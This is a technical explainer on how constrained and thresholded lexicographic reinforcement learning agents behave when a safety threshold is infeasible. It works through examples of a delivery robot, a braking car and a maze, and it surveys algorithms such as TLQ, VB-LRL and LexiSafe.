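# Infeasible safety thresholds in lexicographic and constrained reinforcement learning agents

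## What it means for a safety threshold to be out of reach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to outcomes, such as one point for each parcel delivered. A designer who subtracts points for collisions must decide how many deliveries offset one collision, and the agent will then accept a collision if it allows enough extra deliveries. Many designers therefore keep safety out of the reward and set a separate limit for it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could damage itself or the plant, or harm people working nearby.

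People often choose a safety threshold before they know what the agent can achieve. If the threshold is so strict that no behaviour available to the agent satisfies it, it is infeasible. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by copying demonstrations, identifies user-chosen thresholds as one source of infeasibility. It adds that a system that learns its constraints from data may be more likely to have constraints it cannot satisfy.

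An agent still acts when its limit is infeasible. Its behavior depends on how the designer specified the limit, which is commonly done in one of two ways.

### Policies, values and costs

Both model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position or a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy can choose randomly among several.

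The return of a policy, J(π), is the total reward it earns on average, starting from wherever the agent may start:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Later rewards count for less when the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 1, the total is a plain sum, as in the robot and car examples that follow. The value of a state is the same total counted from that state onward. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total that follows if the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. An agent with good estimates of Q-values can act without a model of its environment by taking the available action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning is the standard method for estimating Q-values from experience.

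Each unsafe event adds to a second running total, the cost C(π), which has its own values and Q-values. A policy's safety value is its expected cost with the sign reversed, so a policy with an expected cost of 3 has a safety value of −3, and higher values are safer. The minimum achievable cost is the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach.

### Two ways to write down a limit

In a constrained MDP, the feasible set contains every policy whose expected cost is at most d, the budget. The solution is the policy in that set with the highest return. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own budget, and a feasible policy must stay within all of them. Achiam and colleagues take this framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

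Lexicographic ordering begins with a comparison between policies instead. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. In the plain form that *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies, the agent maximizes the first signal, and maximizes the second only among the policies that do best on the first. If safety comes first, reward then has a say only between policies that are exactly equally safe, which may be very few. A threshold loosens this. The agent treats every safety value above the threshold τ as if it were τ, so all sufficiently safe policies tie and reward can choose among them. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the comparison for any number of objectives, with a threshold for each except the last. With one cost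 and one reward, and the threshold at −d to match a budget of d, the two formulations look like this:

| | Constrained MDP | Thresholded lexicographic ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d | Prefer the policy with the higher min(−C(π), −d); if these tie, prefer the higher J(π) |
| When no policy meets the limit | No solution exists | Every policy still has a rank |

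The bottom row follows directly from the definitions, and an example from *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) illustrates it. Leibniz's ass stands halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other. The ass needs a critical amount of food to stay alive and would also like to lose as few plates as possible. One formulation minimizes thefts subject to the ass eating the critical amount. Another ranks policies by the food eaten, counted only up to the critical amount, and breaks ties by the fewest thefts.

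Now suppose that the plates refill so slowly that no policy yields the critical amount of food. The constrained problem then has no solution, and neither the most cautious policy nor the one that comes closest to the threshold is selected by default. The lexicographic ordering still ranks the policies, because Gabor and colleagues required from the outset that it be able to compare any pair. When the ass starves under every policy, the ordering prefers the policy under which it eats more.

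The two formulations are easy to confuse. A footnote to the 2004 revision of that paper thanks a reader for finding a problem in how the original version turned the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The confusion does little harm as long as the limits are feasible. Tercan and Prabhu observe that when an agent can satisfy all its constraints at once, their order of importance no longer matters, and methods for constrained MDPs will also solve the lexicographic problem. The choice of formulation matters most when the limits are infeasible.

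A problem with an infeasible threshold has no mathematical solution, but a training program does not halt when given one. Many constrained learners apply a penalty weight to cost and raise it for as long as the agent exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is infeasible, the weight keeps rising, and the resulting policy depends on the details of the algorithm.

Some lexicographic methods avoid this problem by replacing the threshold with a tolerance, an allowed distance from the best attainable value. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with a request to arrive at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip. The second request can always be met. If the fastest trip takes two hours, it allows two hours and 24 minutes. However, a tolerance doesn't let the designer set a minimum acceptable level of safety.

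### A delivery robot with three routes

A robot must carry a parcel across a site and can choose among three routes. Route A has a cost of 3 and a reward of 2, route B a cost of 4 and a reward of 6, and route C a cost of 8 and a reward of 10. The minimum achievable cost is 3, and choosing a route at random cannot lower it, since no average of 3, 4 and 8 is below 3. A budget of 5 is feasible because routes A and B both fall within it. If the budget is 1, no route is feasible, and the shortfall, which is the minimum achievable cost minus the budget, is 2.

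With a budget of 5, a constrained agent does best by mixing B and C. If it takes C with probability p and B otherwise, its expected cost is 4 + 4p, which reaches 5 at p = 0.25. It then earns 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 on average, one more than B alone. (Mixing A with C also uses the full budget, at 40% C, but earns only 5.2.) Mixtures like this are typical of constrained problems. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), if a feasible policy exists, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. The robot has one budget, so it needs at most one extra route.

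A deterministic lexicographic agent with the threshold at −5 takes B. The safety values of A and B, −3 and −4, both count as −5 because they are above the threshold, so A and B tie on safety and B earns more reward. C's safety value of −8 is worse. If the same ordering were applied to mixed policies, the 25% mixture would rank first, because its safety value of exactly −5 ties with A and B and its reward of 7 is one unit higher than B's. The agent therefore misses that unit because it is deterministic, not because of the ordering. But thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ), the usual learner for this ordering, filters the actions in each state and then picks a single one.

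Whether the missing unit matters depends on the application. The mixing robot meets its budget only on average, and one delivery in four costs 8. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the more worrying example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The same paper notes that the best stochastic policy for a limit on expected cost is efficient to compute, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. In medicine, people often prefer the deterministic policy anyway, according to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022). The loss in reward can be small. On one of that paper's test problems, the deterministic policy came within 1% of the stochastic policy's reward for at least 80% of the starting points.

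At a budget of 1, the constrained problem has no solution, with or without mixing. The lexicographic ranking with a threshold of −1 puts A first, then B, then C, so the robot takes A, which has the lowest cost and the lowest reward.

A budget of exactly 3 is the borderline case, which the robot can meet only by taking A every time. Theorists usually assume something stronger than feasibility, called Slater's condition, which requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. The robot's largest possible margin is the budget minus 3, which is 2 at a budget of 5 and 0 at a budget of 3. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) explains that a positive margin puts a finite bound on the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost. A positive margin also supports strong duality, which means that the problem has the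 same optimal value whether one imposes the budget directly or penalizes cost at the right rate. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality without Slater's condition for problems that score long-run average reward, but still relies on the condition for the bound. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the number of samples that guarantees a good policy grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many samples.

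### Four kinds of infeasibility

The robot with a budget of 1 is the clearest case because no policy meets the limit from any starting point, however long the agent trains. Only a different budget or a different set of routes would help. People also use "infeasible" for three other situations, which have different remedies.

Sometimes the agent can meet each limit alone but cannot meet all of them together. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) is about a planner who decides whom to treat under a spending cap while having to reach a minimum share of people. Each requirement may be modest, but the budget may still be too small to reach the required share. The robot has the same problem if its designer asks for a cost of at most 3 and a reward of at least 6. Route A meets the cost limit and routes B and C meet the reward limit, but no mixture meets both, because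 any use of B or C raises the cost above 3.

An agent can sometimes meet a pair of limits by mixing policies, even if none of those policies meets both limits alone. Suppose one route makes 2 units of noise and no dust, another makes 2 units of dust and no noise, and the limits are 1 unit of noise and 1 unit of dust. Neither route meets both limits, but an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them meets both on average. Whether limits conflict can therefore depend on which policies the designer allows.

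When limits conflict, a constrained MDP does not specify which to drop, but a lexicographic agent ranks them by importance. The robot takes A and misses the reward target if cost ranks first, or takes B and misses the cost target by 1 if reward ranks first. Tercan and Prabhu describe how ordinary constrained methods could handle longer lists by testing the most important limit alone, then adding the others in order until the problem becomes infeasible. With K objectives, this requires solving on the order of K constrained problems, or fewer with a binary search. Such conflicts are common where the limits come from law or custom. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a thesis on agents that follow social norms, describes an architecture that takes in the views of several stakeholders and has to settle dilemmas in which no action complies with every norm.

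A limit can also be infeasible from some starting states even though the agent can meet it on average across them. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, where the minimum achievable costs are 3 and 0, and the budget is 2. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) states that such a problem is feasible exactly when the budget is at least the average of the minimum costs over the starting states. That average is 1.5 here, so the constrained MDP has a solution. But the first state is statewise infeasible, because an agent that starts there will exceed the budget whatever it does.

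Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) built the method in *Feasible Actor-Critic* around this distinction. They call a state infeasible if its expected cost exceeds d under every policy, and they require the agent to meet the limit from each feasible starting state separately. In one experiment, a simulated car collected bonuses while avoiding obstacles, with dangerous actions limited to 10% of steps. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that constrains only the average, met the limit with an average of 9.8%, but the trained car broke it in 47 of 100 test episodes. Their own method broke it in 8, but earned a lower return (7.5 against 11.0). Most of the 47 episodes therefore probably began in feasible states, and PPO-Lagrangian could break the limit in them because its average was still within it.

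Ma and colleagues also give a simple example of a state where the threshold really is out of reach. A car approaches a fixed obstacle and can slow down by at most 5 m/s². At speed v its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), so at 20 m/s it needs 400/10 = 40 m. If the obstacle is 30 m away, a collision is certain, because the car can stop in that distance only from about 17 m/s or less. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0, the minimum achievable cost from this state is 1, so nothing the driver does can meet the budget. The driver's choice still matters, because full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 m/s to 10 m/s.

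A car can also drive itself into such a state. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, it can still stop in time, but if it coasts for more than half a second, it will be less than 40 m away, and no policy can prevent a collision. The distance it needs depends on its brakes. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar car that can brake at 10 m/s². From 20 m/s it stops in 20 m, so it would stop 10 m short of an obstacle 30 m away.

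Yang and colleagues use their car to study the remaining case, in which some policy meets the limit but the agent's policy does not. They call a state infeasible if no policy satisfies the constraint from there, and a policy infeasible in a state if that policy fails to satisfy it from there. After 50 training steps, their agent let the car reach a point where a crash was unavoidable. After 10,000 steps under the same constraint, the car avoided the obstacle. The set of states from which the learned policy is safe usually starts small and grows with training. Short-sighted planning has a similar effect. A controller that checked for collisions only a few steps ahead sometimes crashed from states in which prompt full braking would have avoided the obstacle.

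These situations are hard to tell apart during training. A robot with a budget of 5 that has tried only route C records a cost of 8, and a robot with a budget of 1 that has already found route A records a cost of 3. Both are over budget, and a learner that receives only the excess will respond to both in the same way. More exploration will solve the first robot's problem but not the second's, because no route meets the second robot's budget. Ma and colleagues train an extra network partly to make this distinction in each state.

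## How a clipped safety objective falls back to maximizing safety

When a safety threshold is infeasible, a thresholded lexicographic agent maximizes safety without needing a special rule. It clips each action's safety value at the threshold before comparing actions, and clipping changes nothing when every value is already below the threshold. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest raw safety value. Reward matters only if actions tie for that value.

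### Why clipping has no effect below the threshold

Gabor and colleagues used clipping to create ties on the first criterion so that the second could affect the choice. Some tasks have many ties without clipping. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player often has several winning moves and can pick the one that ends the game soonest. But two policies will rarely give Leibniz's ass exactly the same amount of food, so without clipping the number of stolen plates would almost never matter.

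The threshold has to be on the same scale as the values. Suppose the ass needs 0.2 units of food per step and the discount factor is 0.99. The threshold should then be the discounted total of that food, 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. A designer who forgot discounting and summed the food over 1,000 steps would set it at 200. No policy could reach that, because even a full unit of food at every step has a discounted total of only 100.

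For an action a in state s, the clipped safety value is

min(τ, Q(s, a))

If any actions reach the threshold τ, their clipped values tie at τ and the agent chooses among them by reward. If none do, min(τ, Q(s, a)) = Q(s, a) for every action, so the action with the highest clipped value is the safest one. If the ass needs 20 units and its two policies yield 12 and 9, clipping changes neither value, and it chooses the policy that yields 12.

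Reward has very little influence when no action meets the threshold. Suppose the delivery robot had a fourth route with a cost of 3.01 and a reward of 9. With a budget of 5, the robot would take this route because it ties with A and B on safety and has a higher reward than either. With a budget of 1, the robot would take route A, giving up 7 units of reward to reduce the cost by 0.01.

Estimation errors make this worse. Alcaraz points out that two actions with estimated values of 0.999 and 0.998 may be equivalent, and that a strict comparison will still discard one of them. Clipping makes such errors harmless above the threshold by removing the difference, but below it they can determine which action the agent takes.

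Exact ties in safety value occur when the agent's actions can't change the cost. For the car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, braking and accelerating both have a safety value of −1, so the agent chooses between them by reward.

The argument so far assumes that the agent's Q-values are correct, but Gabor and colleagues clip the value at every step of the calculation, which can understate what a policy achieves. An agent may therefore fall back to maximizing safety even though it could have reached the threshold.

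### Choosing an action step by step

TLQ applies this comparison separately in each state. The thesis by Alcaraz sets out a version that it attributes to Emery Neufeld, whose agents learn one Q-function for reward and another for violations of social or legal norms. Each violation counts −1, so a violation value of −2 means that the agent expects to break two norms. The procedure is:

1. Start with every action available in the current state.
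2. Take the most important objective and find the actions whose Q-values are at least its threshold.
3. If there are any, keep them all. If there are none, keep the action with the highest Q-value, or several if they tie exactly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next objective, looking only at the actions that remain.
5. After the last objective, take any action that is left.

The second half of step 3 is the fallback. It also applies to reward, the last objective, because designers usually set the reward threshold to infinity. No action can reach that threshold, so the agent keeps the action with the highest reward. When the safety threshold is out of reach, the agent maximizes safety in the same way.

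A programmer can easily leave this branch out. In their main text, Tercan and Prabhu describe the acceptable actions as those with values above the threshold. If no action qualifies, their selection procedure looks for the best action in an empty set. The formula in their appendix avoids this problem by accepting every action whose clipped value equals the largest clipped value in that state, so at least one action always qualifies.

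When the set of allowed actions is empty, the agent's behavior depends on its code. Some programs stop with an error. Others assign each rejected action a value of minus infinity and then choose the action with the largest value. If every value is minus infinity, common numerical libraries return the first one, so the agent takes whichever action the programmer listed first. Stopping with an error is better because someone will notice it.

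### The robot as its budget shrinks

The following table applies the procedure to the delivery robot's three original routes, with the threshold at minus the budget.

| Budget | Routes that reach the threshold | Route taken | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A and B | B | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | A and B | B | 4 | 6 |
| 3.9 | A | A | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | None | A, by the fallback | 3 | 2 |

The reward falls from 6 to 2 when the budget drops below 4, because B no longer ties with A on safety. (If the code kept only values strictly higher than the threshold, the reward would fall at 4 itself.) But a budget of 3.9 is still feasible, since A uses only 3. The budget becomes infeasible below 3, and the robot's behavior doesn't change there. It takes A at budgets of 3.9, 2.9, 1 and 0.

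Someone who watches the robot take A every day therefore cannot tell whether its budget is demanding or impossible, let alone how large the shortfall is. Checking whether the program ran its fallback branch for safety would show whether the budget is impossible, because that branch runs only when no action reaches the threshold.

A robot that could mix routes would give more warning, because its reward would fall gradually as the budget tightened. At a budget of 3.9, it could take B 90% of the time and A otherwise, for an average reward of 5.6. At 3.5, it would split its trips evenly between the two and earn an average of 4. Its reward would not fall to 2 until the budget reached 3, and it too would then take A at every lower budget.

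This insensitivity protects a designer who does not know the minimum achievable cost, because setting the budget too low cannot make the robot less safe. A budget of 0 produces the same route as a budget of 3. But if the designer would have accepted a cost of 4, an unrealistic budget loses 4 units of reward to reduce the cost by 1, and the robot's behavior gives the designer no reason to reconsider the budget.

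### Several thresholds in order of importance

With a longer list of thresholds, the same procedure determines which ones the agent gives up. Tercan and Prabhu describe the task as finding the largest k for which the agent can meet the k most important thresholds together. The agent meets those k thresholds and then does as well as it can on the next objective. Objectives lower on the list can only break exact ties.

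Suppose the robot's designer ranks three limits above reward, in this order: a cost of at most 5, at most 2 units of noise, and at most 20 minutes of travel. Route C exceeds the cost limit. Route A makes 4 units of noise and takes 10 minutes, while route B makes 3 units and takes 30 minutes. Neither A nor B meets the noise limit, so the robot takes B, which is quieter, and arrives 10 minutes late.

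Route A would have met the time limit, but the robot chose B to get one unit closer to a noise limit that it could not meet anyway. If the designer relaxes the noise limit to 4, both routes satisfy it, the time limit rules out B, and the robot takes A. One infeasible limit near the top of the list can stop all the limits below it from affecting the agent's choice, including ones that the agent could easily have met.

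The same thing happens in an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters directly instead of comparing Q-values. At each step, Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm works on the most important objective that is still below its threshold. It moves only in directions that should not reduce the objectives already above theirs. They tested it on two functions of x and y:

F₁ = −4x² − y² + xy, with a threshold of −0.5

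F₂ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 0.5)², with no threshold

The algorithm increased only F₁ until it reached its threshold of −0.5, then improved F₂ while keeping F₁ above that threshold. The maximum of F₁ is 0, at x = y = 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would have kept moving toward that point and never optimized F₂. F₂ is −1.25 there, while its maximum is 0.

Methods that don't rank their constraints can instead fall back to ignoring safety. Tercan and Prabhu describe an earlier algorithm by Uchibe and Doya (2008) that also looks for a direction compatible with every violated constraint. When it finds none, it ignores the most violated constraints until a compatible direction exists. An impossible safety limit with a large shortfall could then be the first constraint ignored. Tercan and Prabhu reject this approach for ranked objectives because it doesn't account for which constraint matters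 most.

### Doing without a threshold

An agent with an infeasible safety threshold maximizes safety and uses reward to break ties, just as it would if safety had strict priority and no threshold. A designer who does not know what level of safety is attainable could choose strict priority from the start. *Safety embedding*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, compares the two options. Thresholds are more flexible when some cost is acceptable, but the designer needs to know the range of the cost beforehand. Strict priority usually takes less computation.

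*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* offers a method for designers who want the agent to be as safe as possible but do not know how safe that is. Its value-based algorithm, VB-LRL, replaces the threshold with a tolerance, written δ here because τ already stands for the threshold. (The paper also has a policy-based algorithm, which uses Lagrange multipliers.) For each objective i in order of importance, VB-LRL keeps an action a if

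Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, a′) − δ

where the maximum is over the actions a′ that remain from the previous objectives. The best remaining action always passes this test, so the set is never empty and the program needs no fallback branch. The algorithm then picks at random from the actions that pass for every objective. While learning, it also tries completely random actions, with a probability that shrinks toward zero.

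With a tolerance of 0.5, the robot keeps only routes whose safety value is at least −3.5, so it takes A. With a tolerance of 1, the cutoff is −4, so the robot keeps both A and B and takes B because its reward is higher. Neither calculation uses the budget, so a designer with a budget of 5 would get the same route as one with a budget of 1 if both set the same tolerance.

A fixed tolerance is hard to choose if the designer does not know how large the values will be. The paper's supplement suggests making it a proportion of the best available value. Alcaraz instead uses a percentage of the gap in value between the best and worst actions. In one example from the thesis, three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. A fixed tolerance of 0.3 selects the second action. A tolerance of 10% of the gap allows only 0.1 extra violations, so it selects the first.

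Ordinary Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will make the best possible choice in the next state. VB-LRL changes this rule only by limiting that choice to actions that the more important objectives still allow. Otherwise the robot might value a route because it leads to a rewarding but dangerous shortcut that its safety filter would always block. Gabor and colleagues warned against this mistake in 1998.

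*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that VB-LRL converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually reaches a state where the task ends.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed: their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. This has to hold for every action in every state, so the agent must keep trying all of them.
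- The tolerance is greater than zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of two actions, over all states and objectives.

The first four conditions are standard for Q-learning. The paper calls the last one quite strong, because a designer generally cannot work out the smallest difference in advance. It is also impossible to satisfy if two actions are exactly equally safe, because the smallest difference is then zero. If no two actions are equally safe, a tolerance this small leaves only the safest action in each state, so reward never affects the choice. The condition is probably meant to refer to the smallest difference between unequal values, in which case actions tied for safest all remain available and the tolerance only compensates for estimation errors.

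The robot example shows how restrictive this is. The smallest difference in the example is 1, between the costs of A and B, so the theorem covers only tolerances below 1, all of which select A. It doesn't cover a tolerance of 1, which lets the robot earn more by taking B.

For larger tolerances, the paper proves a weaker result. If the first four conditions hold, then in the limit the learned policy π satisfies

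J₁(π*) − J₁(π) ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

where π* is a lexicographically optimal policy and J₁ is the return on the most important objective. The agent can give up as much as δ at every step, and the discounted sum δ + γδ + γ²δ + … equals δ/(1 − γ). With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 10. A tolerance that looks small for a single decision can therefore permit a large loss of safety over a long task.

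The same bound holds for the second objective but not for any later one. A tolerance on the first objective can allow an action that does much better on the second. This raises the standard for the second objective, and the action that was best for the third may no longer meet it.

Tercan and Prabhu object that a method whose guarantee requires very small tolerances amounts to strict priority. They report that in earlier work on tolerances, those that guaranteed convergence were generally too small to be useful for expressing preferences, although larger ones could work well in practice.

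All these procedures list the available actions and compare them, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extends the tolerance rule to such cases. The method gives every action outside the tolerance a value of minus infinity and keeps the lowest-priority objective's values for the rest. The agent then samples from the permitted actions, favoring those with higher values.

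### Learning safety first from recorded data

The methods above learn by trying actions, including unsafe ones. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies lexicographic priority to offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. The method first trains the policy to minimize cost, then trains the same neural network to maximize reward. In both phases, the policy must stay close to the one that generated the data, because the agent cannot test its predictions about unfamiliar actions.

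Unlike VB-LRL, LexiSafe takes a cost budget, κ. The reward phase may use any policy whose expected cost is at most κ, and a Lagrange multiplier penalizes cost whenever the estimate exceeds κ. LexiSafe's average cost was within the budget on each of 12 simulated robot tasks. On the five tasks that limited the robot's speed, it used 65% of the budget on average, while a competing method, LSPC-O, used 15% and earned almost the same reward (0.77 against 0.79 on a normalized scale). Reward training evidently moved LexiSafe's policy away from the lowest cost it could have achieved.

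A second version ranks several costs. In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues ranked crashes first, speeding second and reward last, then swapped the first two. In both orders, the LexiSafe agent brought the first cost within its limit, then the second, and only then improved its reward. They compared it with an agent that subtracted weighted costs from its reward. With the weight on speeding fixed at 1, they tried weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes, but none made that agent as safe as LexiSafe.

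LexiSafe could meet the limits used in these experiments, but its formal definition does not cover limits that no policy can meet. If no policy has an expected cost of at most κ, the reward phase has no policies to choose from. TLQ has the same gap at the level of single actions, because its definition lacks a branch for when no action meets the threshold. In practice, when no policy meets the limit, LexiSafe's multiplier keeps rising, as in other constrained learners.

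The guarantee on cost also requires a feasible budget. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected cost after the safety phase is at most the budget κ plus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, but they assume that the safest policy meets the budget. The delivery robot with a budget of 1 violates this assumption because every route costs at least 3. If the bound applied, enough data would bring the robot's expected cost close to 1, which is impossible.

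Offline learning can make that assumption false even when the budget is feasible in the real environment. If the robot's records include only trips on routes B and C, the policy has to stay close to those two routes, and the lowest cost it can learn to achieve is about 4. The learned policy then can't meet a budget of 3.5, although the robot could by taking route A.

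## When lexicographic learners treat a reachable threshold as unreachable

A TLQ agent runs its fallback when no action's estimated value reaches the threshold. If the estimates are too low, or if the agent compares them with the wrong number, it falls back even though some policy meets the threshold. A logged fallback therefore proves that the threshold is infeasible only if the estimates and the comparison are both right. More training doesn't always fix these errors, because several come from the algorithm's own formulas.

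### Clipping inside the recursion

Q-learning builds the value of an action from the values of the states that follow it. In the version that Gabor and colleagues proposed, the agent clips the result at every step, so each estimate rests on numbers that the agent has already clipped:

Q̂(s, a) = min( τ, r(s, a) + γ E[ max Q̂(s′, a′) ] )

Here r is the objective's immediate reward (for safety, the negative of the cost), and the maximum is over the actions that more important objectives still allow.

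Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 1 and can take a shortcut with two equally likely outcomes, one costing 0 and the other costing 2. The expected cost is 1, so the shortcut meets the budget. But the recursion clips the good outcome's safety value from 0 to the threshold of −1 and leaves the bad outcome's value at −2. The average is then −1.5, an apparent cost of 1.5, so the robot falls back. Clipping halves the difference between the two outcomes, so the good one no longer offsets the bad one enough to meet the budget.

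A false fallback of this kind can make the robot less safe. If another route always has a cost of 1.2, the robot takes it instead of the shortcut, because 1.2 is less than 1.5. The robot then exceeds a budget that the shortcut would have met.

When costs accumulate over several steps, clipping causes errors even without randomness. Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot incurs route A's cost of 3 in three steps of 1 each. Working backwards, the learner clips the last step's cost of 1 up to 5, then adds 1 for each earlier step, reaching a total of 7. The recursion in effect assumes that every safe future uses up the whole budget, so route A appears to exceed the budget even though its true cost is 3.

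The corrected 2004 version of Gabor and colleagues' paper describes the clipped value as a lower bound on the true one, so the approximation never overestimates a policy's value. If the clipped value reaches the threshold, the policy meets it, but the agent may overlook other policies that also meet it, including the best one.

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clipping also leaves very little room for error when a neural network estimates the values. The braking car at 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle can still stop, so its true safety value is 0, but with a threshold of −0.5 the agent stores −0.5. If the network estimates the next state's value at −0.51 and the discount factor is 0.99, the updated value is 0.99 × −0.51, or about −0.505. This is below the threshold, so an error of 0.01 makes a safe state look unsafe.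 Without clipping, the value of 0 would leave a margin of 0.5.

To fix this, Li and Czarnecki learn unclipped values and relax the comparison only when the agent chooses an action. The robot's shortcut then has a value of −1 and passes. They also replace the fixed threshold with a tolerance, because a network's values may be too inaccurate to compare with a fixed number.

Li and Czarnecki tested their unclipped agent on a simulated car at a busy intersection, ranking collision avoidance above traffic rules, and traffic rules above comfort and speed. After 30 hours of training, the collision rate was 10.9%, compared with 32.9% for an agent that maximized a weighted sum of the same rewards. Failures to yield fell from 8.5% to 0.9%. A version that learned about each surrounding vehicle separately reduced the collision rate to 3.6%. They did not test a clipped TLQ agent, so it is unclear how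 much of the improvement came from removing the clipping.

### One threshold for every state

Even with perfectly accurate values, a single threshold can be wrong for most states. Tercan and Prabhu show this with a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour takes four steps and avoids it. The detour is the better policy because it also reaches the goal.

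Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on entering the goal and nothing before that, with a discount factor of 0.9. The values for the first objective, assuming that the agent takes the shortest path after the move shown, are:

| Position | Move | Steps to the goal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Onto the bad tile | 2 | 0.9 |
| Start | Sideways, to begin the detour | 4 | 0.729 |
| Beside the goal | Into the goal | 1 | 1 |
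| Beside the goal | Into the wall, staying put | 2 | 0.9 |

If the threshold is 1, only the last step into the goal meets it. At the start, neither move meets the threshold, so the agent takes the one with the higher value and crosses the bad tile. Although the agent can reach the goal from every square, it acts as though it can't until it is one step away, and its second objective has no influence before then.

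Lowering the threshold to 0.729 permits the detour, but the agent can then get stuck beside the goal. Bumping into the wall there has a value of 0.9, which also meets the threshold, and touches no bad tile, so neither objective favors entering the goal over bumping into the wall. The agent can keep bumping into the wall forever because the 0.9 is calculated each time as if it will enter the goal on the next step. Without discounting, every move has a value of 1, so the agent has the same problem everywhere.

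A tolerance does not help. To permit the detour at the start, the tolerance must be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. To rule out the wall beside the goal, it must be less than 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For a goal reward of R and a tolerance of δ, the two requirements are

Rγ(1 − γ²) ≤ δ < R(1 − γ)

and both can hold only if γ + γ² < 1, which means a discount factor below about 0.62. With a discount factor of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.4 would work, but a reward ten steps away would then count for about a thousandth of its face value. Designers usually choose discount factors close to 1.

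Percentage tolerances fail for the same reason. The detour reduces the value by 19% and a wasted move reduces it by 10%, so any percentage that allows the detour also allows the agent to waste a move, and then another. Replacing the goal reward with a penalty of 1 per step doesn't help either, because the detour takes two extra steps and a wasted move takes only one.

VB-LRL, the tolerance method from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoids clipping errors because it learns unclipped values. But its convergence theorem covers only tolerances below 0.1 in this maze, and the agent crosses the bad tile at those tolerances.

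TLQ can succeed when the second objective rewards finishing quickly. In Deep Sea Treasure, a common test problem, a submarine looks for treasure, and a second objective of saving time pushes it to end the episode. According to Tercan and Prabhu, this probably explains why earlier experiments did not reveal the fault.

Tercan and Prabhu's longer maze has four rows of bad tiles, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4, and avoiding each row takes two extra steps. A designer might reasonably want the agent to avoid only the worse tiles. With a discount factor of 0.9, a threshold that permits the first detour can be at most 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. Values rise as the agent approaches the goal, so that threshold also permits every later detour. A tolerance has the opposite effect, since one large enough to permit the last detour also permits all the earlier ones.

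Tercan and Prabhu tried to stop the agent from wasting moves by changing how it learns. Their "informed targets" calculate the first objective's value from the action the agent would actually take next, instead of the action that is best for that objective. If the agent keeps bumping into the wall, the value of doing so falls below the threshold, and the agent enters the goal instead. But once the agent's policy is to enter the goal, a single bump beforehand has a value of 0.9 again and passes the threshold, so the cycle restarts. A buffer around the threshold can keep these swings from changing the agent's behavior, but the quality of the final policy then depends on the initial values.

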